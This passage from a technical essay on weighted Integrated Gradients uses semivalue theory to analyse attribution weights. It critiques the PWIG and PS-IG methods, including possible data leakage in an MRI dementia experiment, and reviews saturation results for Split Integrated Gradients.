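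One of the two proofs that Dubey and colleagues give shows where t comes from. Fix a player i and describe a random coalition by a sequence of yes-or-no variables, one for each other player. By symmetry, the probabilities do not depend on the order of the sequence. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, every such infinite sequence can be generated by first drawing a bias t, then tossing a coin with that bias for each of the other players. The distribution of t is ξ.

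### The theorem for a continuum of players

The second theorem covers a large class of games with infinitely many players, including the differentiable games that correspond to models. For these games, the semivalues are exactly the integrals against a bounded, non-negative function g with integral 1. With features in place of players, this is the formula for weighted IG with a normalised weight. The general form was therefore already 46 years old when Kamalov and colleagues proposed it in 2025, as was a proof that these axioms allow no other.

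The formula satisfies the axioms, as is easy to check. The proof of the converse begins with models whose output depends only on a single weighted sum of the features. Let μᵢ be feature i's share of the change in that sum, and let r(t) be the output's growth rate when the sum has covered a fraction t of its range. Slivers that add equally to the sum are interchangeable, so by symmetry the score of feature i is C(r)μᵢ, where the number C(r) depends only on r. Linearity makes C linear in r, and monotonicity makes it continuous, in the sense that |C(r)| is at most a constant times ∫ |r(t)| dt. By a standard result of functional analysis, C(r) = ∫ g(t) r(t) dt for some bounded g.

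Combinations of these simple models approximate every game in the class, so the same g applies to all of them. For example, x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²]. At the input (1, 1), the weight 2α gives x₁ a score of 8/3 for the first square, 4/3 for the second and 0 for the third, so its score for the product must be ½(8/3 − 4/3) = 2/3, as in the previous section. Finally, projection requires g to integrate to 1. If g were negative on some stretch of the path, a model that rises only there would receive negative scores, which would violate monotonicity.

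In *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, Samet and Tauman (1982) prove a parallel result for pricing goods that a firm produces together. They replace symmetry among slivers with two conditions that are easier to judge. Prices must not depend on the units of measurement, and goods that affect the cost in the same way must have the same price per unit. Their example is a factory that makes red and blue cars at a cost that depends only on the total number of cars.

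Suppose a factory makes one red car and two blue ones, and the total cost is the cube of the number of cars, which is 27 here. With the two colours as players, the Shapley value assigns 10 to red and 17 to blue, so a red car costs 10 and a blue one 8.50. IG assigns 9 and 18, or 9 per car, and any other weight also gives the two colours the same price per car. Yet the Shapley value satisfies the four properties that Kamalov and colleagues proved for weighted IG: linearity, dummy, implementation invariance and the version of symmetry that applies to whole features. Characterising weighted IG therefore also requires a condition like Samet and Tauman's.

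Dropping a different axiom while keeping completeness lets the path vary. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and a condition like monotonicity are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never reverse direction in any feature. The attributions from these methods still sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline. In the semivalue theorem, the path stays straight and only the weight along it varies.

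### Point masses and jumps

The finite theorem allows all the weight to be placed on one value of t, but a bounded g cannot concentrate weight at a single point. Samet and Tauman allow point masses on the path because they consider only cost functions with continuous derivatives, whose gradients are defined everywhere. The continuum theorem also covers functions with kinks. For the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with input 2, the path meets a kink at α = ½, so a point mass there does not give a well-defined score.

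The class also contains functions with unbounded gradients, which is why g must be bounded. The first section derived the weight 1/(2√α), which integrates to 1 but grows without limit near the baseline. For F(x) = √x, with x moving from 0 to 1, the gradient is also 1/(2√α), so the weighted score ∫ 1/(4α) dα is infinite, although the output rises by only 1. If the gradients along the path are bounded, this weight gives a finite score.

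Dubey and colleagues also prove that the maximum of g determines how much a weight can inflate the scores. If no feature ever lowers the output on its way from baseline to input, the scores sum to at most max g times the true change in output, and some models come arbitrarily close to this limit. The limit is 2 for g = 2α and 100 for a weight spread evenly over one hundredth of the path, so concentrating the weight near a single point makes the total very sensitive to where the output rises.

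If a model's output jumps, as a decision tree's does, we must also choose how much credit to assign for the jump. *Semi-Values of Political Economic Games* (Neyman, 1982) studies games that combine a differentiable function with a majority vote, so the worth jumps when the coalition reaches a certain size. A continuous semivalue on these games consists of a function g and a separate non-negative constant that multiplies the jump. The axioms do not link the two, so choosing g does not determine the constant.

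### What the weight on t means

In a finite game, t is the chance that each other player is present. Putting all the weight at t = 0 gives v({i}), the effect of adding player i alone. Putting it all at t = 1 gives the leave-one-out effect, v(N) − v(N without i), which is the effect of removing i from the full set of players N.

At t = ½, all coalitions of the other players are equally likely, and the average marginal contribution is the Banzhaf value (the Banzhaf index mentioned earlier). Owen (1975) showed in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* that it is the derivative of the multilinear extension at the midpoint of the cube. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that the weighted Banzhaf value moves the point mass from ½ to another number τ between 0 and 1.

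Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, use a continuous family of weights instead. They draw t from a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

t^(b−1) (1 − t)^(a−1),

where a and b are positive parameters that they call α and β. Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value. With b = 1, a larger a favours small coalitions. With a = 1, a larger b favours large ones, and the score approaches the leave-one-out effect. Li and colleagues print the exponents as 1 − b and 1 − a, which would reverse these effects. The two weights in the earlier examples, 2(1 − t) and 2t, are Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2).

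The table compares the rules on three games, each with three players. The full coalition is worth 1 in every game, and each entry is one player's score.

| Rule | Distribution of t | All three needed | Any one suffices | Two of three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added alone | all at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 2(1 − t) | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Shapley | uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | all at ½ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
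| Beta(1, 2) | 2t | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Leave-one-out | all at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When two of three players are needed, both endpoint rules give every player zero, because one player alone achieves nothing and removing any one player from the full set changes nothing. The Beta rules' attributions add up to the correct total in this game, but not in the other two.

Kwon and Zou's reason for favouring small coalitions comes from data valuation, where the players are training examples and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S. They mislabelled a random tenth of the examples in sets of 200. Correct and mislabelled examples had clearly different marginal contributions to small training sets, but in all the datasets shown, the two groups were indistinguishable once the training set held more than 150 examples. Uniform weighting therefore mixes informative comparisons with noise. This is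 a good argument for training data, because one more example matters little when there are already many, but it doesn't carry over to the features of a single image, some of which may matter only when most of the others are present.

A sampling scheme can also produce a semivalue. Liu and colleagues sample the smallest and largest coalitions more heavily, which reduces the number of evaluations. They prove that the average of their estimates is a semivalue that emphasises those coalitions, rather than the Shapley value.

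### Whole features and faded features

At t = ½, the finite game averages the model's outputs over images in which each pixel is either fully present or at its baseline value, whereas the path method evaluates the model on a single image in which every pixel is halfway between the two. The probability interpretation still holds on the path, but it applies to small increments of a feature rather than whole features. Weight at α = 0 measures the effect of adding the first small increment of a feature to the baseline, and weight at α = 1 measures the effect of removing the last one from the input. For F(x) = x² with x moving from 0 to 1, the gradient at the input gives a score of 2, whereas removing the whole feature lowers the output by 1.

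The two settings agree if F is linear in each feature separately, as x₁x₂ is, because F is then its own multilinear extension. Otherwise a feature's path score can be higher or lower than its semivalue. For the first model in the previous section, (2x₁ − x₁²) + x₂², the weight 2α gives path scores of 2/3 and 4/3. In the finite game each feature is worth 1 alone and the two together are worth 2, so by projection every semivalue gives each feature 1. Weighting the finite game changes the scores only when features interact, while weighting the path can also change them when F is curved in a single feature.

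For min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3), every weight on the path gives all the credit to x₁. In the finite game, the output is zero unless both features are present, so the Shapley value gives each feature ½ and the weight 2t gives each 2/3. A Beta or Banzhaf weighting working well on subsets of features is therefore only weak evidence that the same weight will work well on a path.

### The axioms that single out uniform weight

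Samet and Tauman show that adding either of two conditions to their axioms determines the weight. If revenue must equal cost, which is completeness in another form, the weight is uniform, as in IG. If instead the price of a good must be non-negative whenever the cost function is non-decreasing near the actual production level, even if it decreases elsewhere, all the weight lies at α = 1 and prices are proportional to marginal cost. The production level corresponds to the input, so requiring positivity only near the input excludes IG.

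Lundstrom and Razaviyayn characterise IG in four ways. Besides linearity, dummy and symmetry, they use these conditions:

- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change its score.
- Non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls as any feature moves from baseline to input, no score is negative.
- Proportionality: with a zero baseline, if the output depends only on the sum of the features, the scores are proportional to the features' values.
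- Symmetric monotonicity: if one feature's gradient is never larger than another's, even in a different model, its score per unit of change is not larger either. A feature that does not change scores zero.
- Taylor continuity: the scores for a model's Taylor approximations converge to the scores for the model.

Weighted IG with any normalised g satisfies all of these, as one can check from its formula.

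| Characterisation of IG | Conditions that every normalised weight meets | Condition that forces g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Among single monotone paths | symmetry, affine scale invariance | being a path method, which implies completeness |
| By proportionality | linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | completeness |
| By symmetric monotonicity | linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | completeness |
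| By products of powers | Taylor continuity | dividing each product's full value in proportion to its exponents |

The last condition includes completeness for products of powers, so in all four cases the argument for uniform weight over any other weight depends only on completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend completeness because it lets the size and sign of a score be read as how much the feature raised or lowered the output. They also doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and expect that properties suited to other contexts may exclude IG.

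In cost sharing, completeness ensures that prices recover the total cost. Samet and Tauman report that Cornell University adopted uniformly weighted prices for its internal telephone bills, which had to recover the cost of the service. An explanation of a model has no cost to recover. Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is not essential in machine learning, since rescaling the scores does not change their order. That shows only that a ranking does not need the right total. It doesn't justify a non-uniform weight, which can change the order, so choosing one needs separate support, such as a performance metric.

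Kwon and Zou also prove that two semivalues with the same total in every game are identical. Completeness is thus one of many rules for the total that determine the weight. According to *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values*, for example, the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue with the "total power property", which prescribes a different sum. The same holds on the path. Integrating by parts shows that the weight 2α gives scores that sum to

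∫₀¹ 2α (dh/dα) dα = 2(h(1) − ∫₀¹ h(α) dα),

which is twice the difference between the output at the input and the average output along the path. The weight 2(1 − α) gives twice the difference between that average and the output at the baseline. Someone who prefers either weight to IG should be able to explain why the scores ought to add up to that quantity.

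## Weights that rise toward the input

The semivalue theorem allows any non-negative weight on the path and gives no reason to prefer one shape to another. Firuz Kamalov and two groups of co-authors have published two methods whose weights rise from the baseline end to the input end. The first, Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients (PWIG), appeared in September 2025 with an application to brain scans. The second, Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients (PS-IG), appeared in April 2026 and derives its rising weight from an average over baselines.

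### The dementia experiment

PWIG leaves the choice of g to the user. Kamalov and colleagues say this lets a user focus on one end of the path, with the input end supposedly showing how the model completes its prediction and the baseline end how it begins. They also say that setting g low where the images between baseline and input are unrealistic and the gradients erratic can reduce noise. For time series, they expect a non-uniform weight to show how a feature's importance changes along the path. A plot of the feature's gradient against α would show this directly, whereas any weighted score reduces the whole path to one number.

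Their experiment uses OASIS-1, a public collection of brain MRI scans. They trained a small convolutional network, with four convolutional blocks and three fully connected layers, to sort images of 224 × 224 pixels into four classes: non-demented, very mild, mild and moderate dementia. It reached 99.80 percent accuracy on the validation set. They then computed PWIG with g(α) = e^α and 50 points, clipped the scores at the 60th and 95th percentiles, and marked the highest-scoring regions in green. They report that the green regions coincide with visible atrophy or abnormal shapes in the scans of people with mild and moderate dementia. The maps for non-demented people were more diffuse.

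These maps are the only evidence. Kamalov and colleagues show no IG map of the same scans and report no insertion or deletion test, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the weight from the effect of IG itself. The clipping gives the lowest 60 percent of scores one value and the highest 5 percent another, so only about a third of the pixels keep distinct scores. This clipping would make an IG map look cleaner too.

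The weight is also mild. Divided by its integral, e − 1, it rises from 0.58 at the baseline to 1.58 at the input, and the second half of the path receives 62 percent of the total weight. For the ramp 2α, that figure is 75 percent. In the two-feature example, where IG gives (1, 1), the score of x₂ becomes

∫₀¹ 2α e^α dα / (e − 1) = 2/(e − 1) ≈ 1.16,

and the score of x₁ falls to 0.84. The shift is half as large as the one that 2α produces.

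There is a general limit on how far a weight can move a score. Since g − 1 integrates to zero, one can subtract the average gradient h̄ᵢ from hᵢ without changing the difference between the weighted score and the IG score:

weighted IGᵢ − IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (g(α) − 1)(hᵢ(α) − h̄ᵢ) dα.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral is at most the standard deviation of g along the path times the standard deviation of the gradient. The first factor is 0.29 for the normalised exponential and 0.58 for 2α. A feature with a steady gradient therefore keeps nearly the same score. But if the gradient swings between large positive and negative values, a change of even 0.29 times its standard deviation can reverse the sign of a small score.

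The exponential also does little to reduce the weight at intermediate positions, where Kamalov and colleagues expect unrealistic images to cause noise. The normalised weight at the midpoint is 0.96, almost the same as in IG, and the largest reduction is at the baseline.

### Scan slices from the same person

The case for PWIG thus depends on whether the maps highlight regions that matter in dementia, which presupposes that the network learned to recognise dementia. Its accuracy of 99.80 percent on OASIS-1 is a reason to doubt that it did. Researchers often cut three-dimensional MRI scans into many two-dimensional slices. If slices of one brain appear in both the training and the validation set, the network can score well by recognising the person, which is a form of data leakage. Kamalov and colleagues don't describe how they divided their images between the two sets.

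Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, using 100 patients and 100 healthy people from OASIS-1. When they kept all of a person's slices on the same side of the split, three networks classified 66 to 69 percent of the test slices correctly. When they divided the slices without regard to the person, accuracy rose to between 94 and 99 percent. They then assigned each person a random diagnosis, which left nothing about the disease to learn. The networks still reached 94 to 96 percent with the leaky split.

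The same thing happens with four classes. In *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) tested a popular Kaggle copy of OASIS-1, which contains 86,437 slices from 366 people. Their accuracy was 99.19 percent when they split the data by slice and 79.25 percent when they split it by person. About 78 percent of the people are labelled "non-demented", so always guessing that label would be almost as accurate as their result with the split by person. The moderate class has 488 slices from only two people, too few for the training, validation and test sets to each include a different person from that class. Kamalov and colleagues don't name the copy they used, though their classes and image format match this one.

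Reviews of the field report similar findings. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, examined 44 studies. Those that confirmed a split by person reported accuracies of 66 to 90 percent, while those at high risk of leakage reported 95 to 99 percent. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* finds that few studies using slices or patches report a split by person. The 99.80 percent figure is consistent with leakage, but nobody can confirm leakage without a description of the split.

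Leakage can alter explanations as well as accuracy. Rumala (2023), in *How You Split Matters*, trained three-dimensional networks on repeated scans from another collection. Networks trained on other visits by the people they were tested on reached 97 percent accuracy in cross-validation, compared with 67 percent for networks trained without those visits. On new people, they scored 39 and 42 percent respectively. Rumala then made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which locates the image regions driving a class score. For correctly classified Alzheimer's patients, the maps from the leaky split were more scattered and included areas outside the brain. Sifat and colleagues also found that their slice-based networks responded to borders and background, even after they split the data by person.

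The PWIG maps highlight brain tissue, but this doesn't rule out leakage. The shape of the cortex could help a network identify a person as well as a disease, so an accurate map of a network that had memorised people might highlight the same structures. The weighting formula would be just as valid for such a network, but leakage would undermine the use of clinical plausibility as evidence for the weight.

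### Averaging over baselines on the path

PS-IG offers a more principled reason for a rising weight. It addresses a familiar weakness of IG, its dependence on a single baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) had addressed this in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* with Expected Gradients, which averages IG over baselines from the training data. Kamalov and colleagues instead draw the baselines from the line between x' and x. When x' is black, these baselines are dimmed copies of the image.

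Draw a position s from a probability density p on [0, 1] and use b_s = x' + s(x − x') as the baseline. The remaining change in feature i is (1 − s)(xᵢ − x'ᵢ). A point that lies a fraction u of the way from b_s to x has position α = s + u(1 − s) on the original path, so du = dα/(1 − s). The factors of 1 − s cancel, which leaves

IGᵢ(x; b_s) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫ₛ¹ hᵢ(α) dα.

Moving the baseline along the path thus amounts to leaving out the gradients before s. The gradient at α counts fully if s ≤ α and not at all otherwise. Let P(α) be the probability that s ≤ α, which is the cumulative distribution of p. Averaging over s and exchanging the order of integration gives

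PS-IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ P(α) hᵢ(α) dα.

This is weighted IG with g = P. If s is uniform, the weight is the ramp g(α) = α. Conversely, any smooth weight g that rises from 0 to 1 comes from sampling baselines with density g'.

A weight that starts above zero fits the scheme if the original baseline has a positive probability. The exponential from the dementia experiment, divided by e, rises from 0.37 to 1, so it corresponds to choosing the original baseline 37 percent of the time and a partly faded-in scan otherwise. Apart from a constant factor, the PWIG scores are a mixture of ordinary IG and IG with those later baselines.

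PS-IG also has its own version of completeness, which extends the earlier result for the weight 2α to any p. Each IG explanation in the average accounts for F(x) − F(b_s), so the scores sum to

Σᵢ PS-IGᵢ = F(x) − E[F(b_s)],

where E denotes the average over s. Take the simplified version of Bhat and Raychowdhury's photograph again, with the probability rising evenly to 0.83 in the first quarter of the path and then to 0.89. Its average along the path is about 0.75. Under uniform sampling the scores sum to about 0.14, while IG accounts for the full 0.89. Most of the sampled baselines are dim copies that the classifier already recognises, so PS-IG mainly explains why it is slightly more confident about the full image.

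Normalising rescales the scores, but they still compare the image with dimmed copies of itself. It compensates for the shortened paths by dividing by the integral of P, which is 1 − E[s], their average length as a fraction of the original path. For uniform sampling, this doubles every score and makes the photograph's total 0.28, as in the earlier calculation with 2α.

Kamalov and colleagues describe E[F(b_s)] as a smoothed baseline prediction that is robust to local fluctuations of the model at x'. That is true of the total, since an unusual output at exactly x' hardly affects an average along the whole line. But the line still depends on x'. Erion and colleagues point out that IG can't assign importance to black pixels when the baseline is black. PS-IG has the same limitation, because a pixel that is black in both x' and x is black in every b_s. Expected Gradients avoids this by using training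 images as baselines, since that pixel has other values in some of them.

In a linear model, changing the baseline x' changes the PS-IG scores in the same proportion as the IG scores. Averaging along the line therefore gives little protection against a poorly chosen baseline.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a related method in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*. They assign weights to whole baselines, such as a black, a white and a random image, and keep the weight along each path uniform. A baseline receives more weight if they have to mask fewer pixels, in order of attribution, to lower the output to a set fraction of its original value.

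Compared with equal weights, this improved deletion scores by 19 to 36 percent on seven image classifiers. Part of this gain is expected, because the criterion is itself a deletion test. However, a separate overlap score also rose, by 6 to 19 percent. PS-IG has no comparable rule for choosing p.

### Averaging over faded inputs

Running the same argument from the other end gives a meaning to weights that fall. Keep the baseline x' fixed and explain a faded copy of the input, c_t = x' + t(x − x'), with t drawn from p. The attribution is

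IGᵢ(c_t; x') = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀ᵗ hᵢ(α) dα.

The gradient at α now counts only if t is at least α, which has probability 1 − P(α) for a continuous p. Averaging over t therefore gives weighted IG with a weight that falls from 1 to 0. If t is sampled uniformly, the weight is 1 − α. The scores sum to E[F(c_t)] − F(x'). For the photograph this is about 0.75, the average probability of the dimmed copies. With a baseline-end weight, the scores thus explain the model's outputs on dimmed copies of the image, relative to the baseline.

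For any p, the rising and falling weights add up to 1, so the two averages add up to IG. IG covers both the change from the baseline to a randomly dimmed copy at position s and the change from that copy to the input, while PS-IG covers only the second change. In the two-feature example, the ramp α gives (1/3, 2/3) and 1 − α gives (2/3, 1/3), which add up to IG's (1, 1).

Weights that peak in the middle of the path have a similar interpretation. If we draw two positions on the path independently and uniformly, and use IG to explain the brighter copy with the dimmer one as the baseline, the chance that α lies between them is 2α(1 − α). The average attribution is therefore IG weighted by 2α(1 − α). This weight integrates to 1/3, the average distance between the two positions.

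A user can learn from these identities what a weight compares, but not whether that comparison is the right one. Someone who wants to know why a classifier found a dog in a photograph probably wants to compare the photograph with an image that contains no dog, so a faint copy of the same dog is a poor baseline.

### Computing the average

Because of the equivalence with a weighted integral, an evenly spaced sum can replace averaging over random baselines. The error from averaging over m random baselines typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, while the error of an evenly spaced sum with m points shrinks in proportion to 1/m when the gradient varies smoothly. Making the result ten times as accurate therefore takes 100 times as many random baselines but only ten times as many evenly spaced points. On a sigmoid function of three variables, Kamalov and colleagues found that the evenly spaced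 sum had errors orders of magnitude smaller for the same number of gradient evaluations.

They also list as an advantage that the sum avoids computing a full path integral for every sampled baseline. Random sampling doesn't need those integrals either. Erion and colleagues draw the baseline and the path position together, so each sample needs only one gradient. The same method works for PS-IG if we draw s and u, compute the gradient at position s + u(1 − s), and multiply it by (1 − s)(xᵢ − x'ᵢ). The evenly spaced sum still converges faster, but random sampling no longer requires extra gradients for each baseline.

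The faster rate is also not an advantage over IG, which has the same rate and takes the same amount of computation. In ReLU networks the gradient jumps, and the error of the evenly spaced sum is at most the total size of the jumps in the weighted gradient, divided by m. The rate is still 1/m, but with thousands of jumps the error can remain large at practical values of m.

### The claim about noise

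Kamalov and colleagues also argue that the ramp g = α makes scores more stable. Their model, described in the first section, treats the gradient as a smooth signal μᵢ(α) plus white noise of strength σ², so a score has variance σ²(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)² ∫₀¹ g(α)² dα. The ramp reduces this variance to a third of IG's, but normalising the weight removes this advantage.

The simulation added independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 to the gradients of three functions and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. The last column of the table below multiplies the simulation's ratio by 4 because normalising the ramp doubles every score.

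| Function | Variance, IG | Variance, g = α | Ratio | Ratio for g = 2α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 0.00992 | 0.00333 | 0.336 | 1.34 |
| x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₃² | 0.01003 | 0.00335 | 0.334 | 1.33 |
| Sigmoid of 10(x̄ − 0.5), with x̄ the mean feature | 0.00982 | 0.00333 | 0.339 | 1.36 |

The three rows agree because the variance depends on the added noise and the weight, not on the function. The simulation therefore confirms the formula but does not test whether it describes a neural network.

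In the first function every gradient is 1, so the ramp halves the signal but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 58 percent of its original value. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by 13 percent. Multiplying every IG score by 0.58 would also cut the variance to a third, but it would not make the result more stable.

Their theorem guarantees a lower variance than IG for every continuous density p, even one that places nearly all sampled baselines close to the input. In that case, P is near zero on most of the path and the variance almost vanishes, but the scores almost vanish too.

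For any normalised weight g(α), the variance exceeds IG's by the fraction ∫₀¹ (g(α) − 1)² dα, which measures how far the weight is from uniform. The excess is 8 percent for the normalised exponential and 33 percent for 2α. Spreading all the weight evenly over the last tenth of the path makes the variance ten times IG's.

In the simulation, using more points is a simpler way to reduce the noise. Averaging 100 independent draws with variance 1 should give a variance of about 0.01, so tripling the number of points would cut IG's variance to a third and leave the signal intact.

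### How realistic the white-noise model is

The idea that gradients resemble white noise comes from Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They plotted the gradients of ReLU networks with a single input at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, and with 24 layers it resembled white noise. They also proved that in plain networks the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer. Gradients kept much more structure in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. With suitable normalisation and rescaling, the correlation in these networks falls only in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers.

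These results describe untrained networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training, and people use IG to explain trained networks. The theorem also concerns pairs of inputs that share no more active units than chance would produce. Neighbouring points on an IG path are nearly identical images, so their gradients should be more alike than those of such pairs.

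Correlated noise changes which weight is best, but correlation alone doesn't favour the input end. Suppose the noise has the same statistics in both directions along the path. A weight and its mirror image then give the same variance, and their average gives at most that variance. So if the signal is constant, every rising weight has a symmetric alternative that is at least as good. Emphasising the input end is justified only if the noise is stronger near the baseline or the signal is stronger near the input.

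The evidence on where the noise is along the path is mixed. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* follows 100 ImageNet photographs along the path in 200 steps. On average, the output is flat at first, then changes rapidly, then saturates. The paper describes the gradient spikes as noisier in both the flat and saturated stretches. A rising weight would suppress the noise near the baseline but amplify it near the input.

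*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes the speckle in IG maps to fine detail that enters the path too early and triggers erratic gradients. It proposes a different path that adds coarse structure first. On a straight line from a black baseline, the ratio of fine detail to coarse structure is the same at every position, and both are strongest at the input. The argument therefore supports changing the path, but it doesn't show that the input end of a straight path is less noisy.

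### When weight near the input helps

There is still a sound argument for a rising weight. Under white noise, the ratio of a feature's signal to its noise is proportional to

∫₀¹ g(α) μᵢ(α) dα / √(∫₀¹ g(α)² dα).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is largest when g is proportional to μᵢ. The matched filter, which radar engineers use to detect an echo of known shape, relies on the same principle. If a feature affects the output mainly near the input, a weight that emphasises the input end can make the feature's effect easier to distinguish from noise.

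In the two-feature example, the gradient for x₂ is 2α. Changing the weight from uniform to 2α raises the expected score for x₂ from 1 to 4/3 and the standard deviation from σ to 1.15σ. The ratio of expected score to standard deviation improves by 15 percent, the most any weighting can achieve for x₂. For x₁, whose gradient is 2 − 2α, the expected score drops to 2/3 while the standard deviation rises by the same amount as for x₂, so the ratio falls by 42 percent. A single weight function can't match both gradients. Giving each feature a weight proportional to its own gradient would make the scores depend on the square of the gradient, which breaks linearity.

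The ramp would also work poorly for the photograph, because about 93 percent of the rise in its probability occurs in the first quarter of the path. With the weight 2α, the signal-to-noise ratio of the summed scores is only 27 percent of its value under IG.

If the signal is constant along the path but the noise is not, the best normalised weight is inversely proportional to the noise variance at each position. For example, if the noise variance is 4σ² on the first half of the path and σ² on the second, the best weight is 0.4 on the first half and 1.6 on the second. For a feature that changes by 1, this weighting lowers the variance of the score from 2.5σ² under uniform weighting to 1.6σ², a reduction of 36 percent with no loss of signal.

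When the signal varies, the same weight introduces a systematic error. The expected score of x₂ becomes 0.4 × 0.25 + 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.3, while IG's is 1. If the aim is to estimate the IG score, the total squared error is 0.09 + 1.6σ² with the weight and 2.5σ² without it. The weight helps only if σ² exceeds 0.1, which gives the IG score a standard deviation above 0.5 around its expected value of 1. Neither the dementia experiment nor the PS-IG simulation measured signal or noise along the path of a trained network, so they can't show whether any real feature meets such a condition.

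## Cutting the path off once the output levels out, and explaining a probability instead of a logit

The ramp and the exponential in the previous section give the most weight to gradients near the input. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) did the reverse for image classifiers by discarding the last part of the path, where the output has nearly stopped changing. The remaining gradients gave better explanations on two tests.

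### The saturation argument

The reason for distrusting that part of the path comes from an earlier paper, *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled thirty ImageNet photographs from black to full brightness and recorded the probability a classifier gave its top class. For most photographs, this probability levelled off by about α = 0.2. The logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) and the activity of the network's intermediate layers levelled off too.

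Gradients from such a saturated region can mislead. In a photograph of a reflex camera, the largest gradients at the full image lay to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the camera's probability slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the prediction did not depend on them. At low α, the largest gradients lay on the camera itself and were much larger than those at high α, which were nearly zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the gradients at low α mainly drove the prediction. If so, IG needs no special weighting, because the gradients in the saturated region are too small to affect the average.

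Miglani and colleagues tested this on logits. They chose a fraction ψ, such as 0.9, and defined the cut-off α* as the first position at which the output has completed more than that fraction of its total rise:

α* = inf{α : F(x' + α(x − x')) > F(x') + ψ(F(x) − F(x'))}.

Their method, Split Integrated Gradients, divides the integral there:

LeftIGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀^α* ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x')) dα
RightIGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫_α*^1 ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x')) dα.

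LeftIG and RightIG add up to IG. Completeness holds on each part of the path, so the LeftIG scores sum to ψ(F(x) − F(x')) and the RightIG scores sum to (1 − ψ)(F(x) − F(x')). With ψ = 0.9, RightIG accounts for a tenth of the rise in the output. If the saturation argument held for logits, the RightIG scores would be small.

The experiment used 2,500 ImageNet images and three networks. The baseline was zero, which is a uniform grey after the usual normalisation, and each integral used 200 steps. The table gives averages over the images, and its cosine similarities are for ψ = 0.9. The norm of a set of scores is the square root of the sum of their squares.

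| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α* for ψ = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| α* for ψ = 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Norm of RightIG / norm of LeftIG, ψ = 0.9 | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Norm of RightIG / norm of LeftIG, ψ = 0.99 | 1.57 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Cosine similarity, LeftIG and RightIG | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, LeftIG and IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, RightIG and IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

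For Inception-v3, scores from the part of the path that produced the last 10 percent of the logit's rise were about two and a half times as large as those from the rest of the path. Even the scores from the last 1 percent of the rise were larger than those from the first 99 percent. LeftIG and RightIG highlighted different pixels, as their low cosine similarity shows. The high similarity between RightIG and IG adds little information, because IG is the sum of LeftIG and RightIG, and the longer of two vectors always makes the smaller angle with their sum.

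Much of RightIG's size comes from the length of the part of the path it covers. On an Inception-v3 path with the average cut-off, the right part is 2.6 times as long as the left, which is close to the ratio of the norms. Miglani and colleagues give the same explanation. The gradients are smaller after the cut-off than before it, but they stay well above zero for most of the path.

### Two tests of LeftIG

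To test faithfulness, Miglani and colleagues replaced pixels with the baseline, 10 percent at a time, once from the top of the attribution ranking and once from the bottom. They then measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking better separates pixels that matter to the model from those that do not. To test stability, they added ten small random perturbations to each image and recorded the largest relative change in the scores.

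| | LeftIG | IG | RightIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area between curves, Inception-v3 (higher is better) | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| Area between curves, ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| Area between curves, VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |
| Sensitivity, Inception-v3 (lower is better) | 0.534 | 0.571 | 0.671 |
| Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.915 |
| Sensitivity, VGG-19 | 0.597 | 0.712 | 0.896 |

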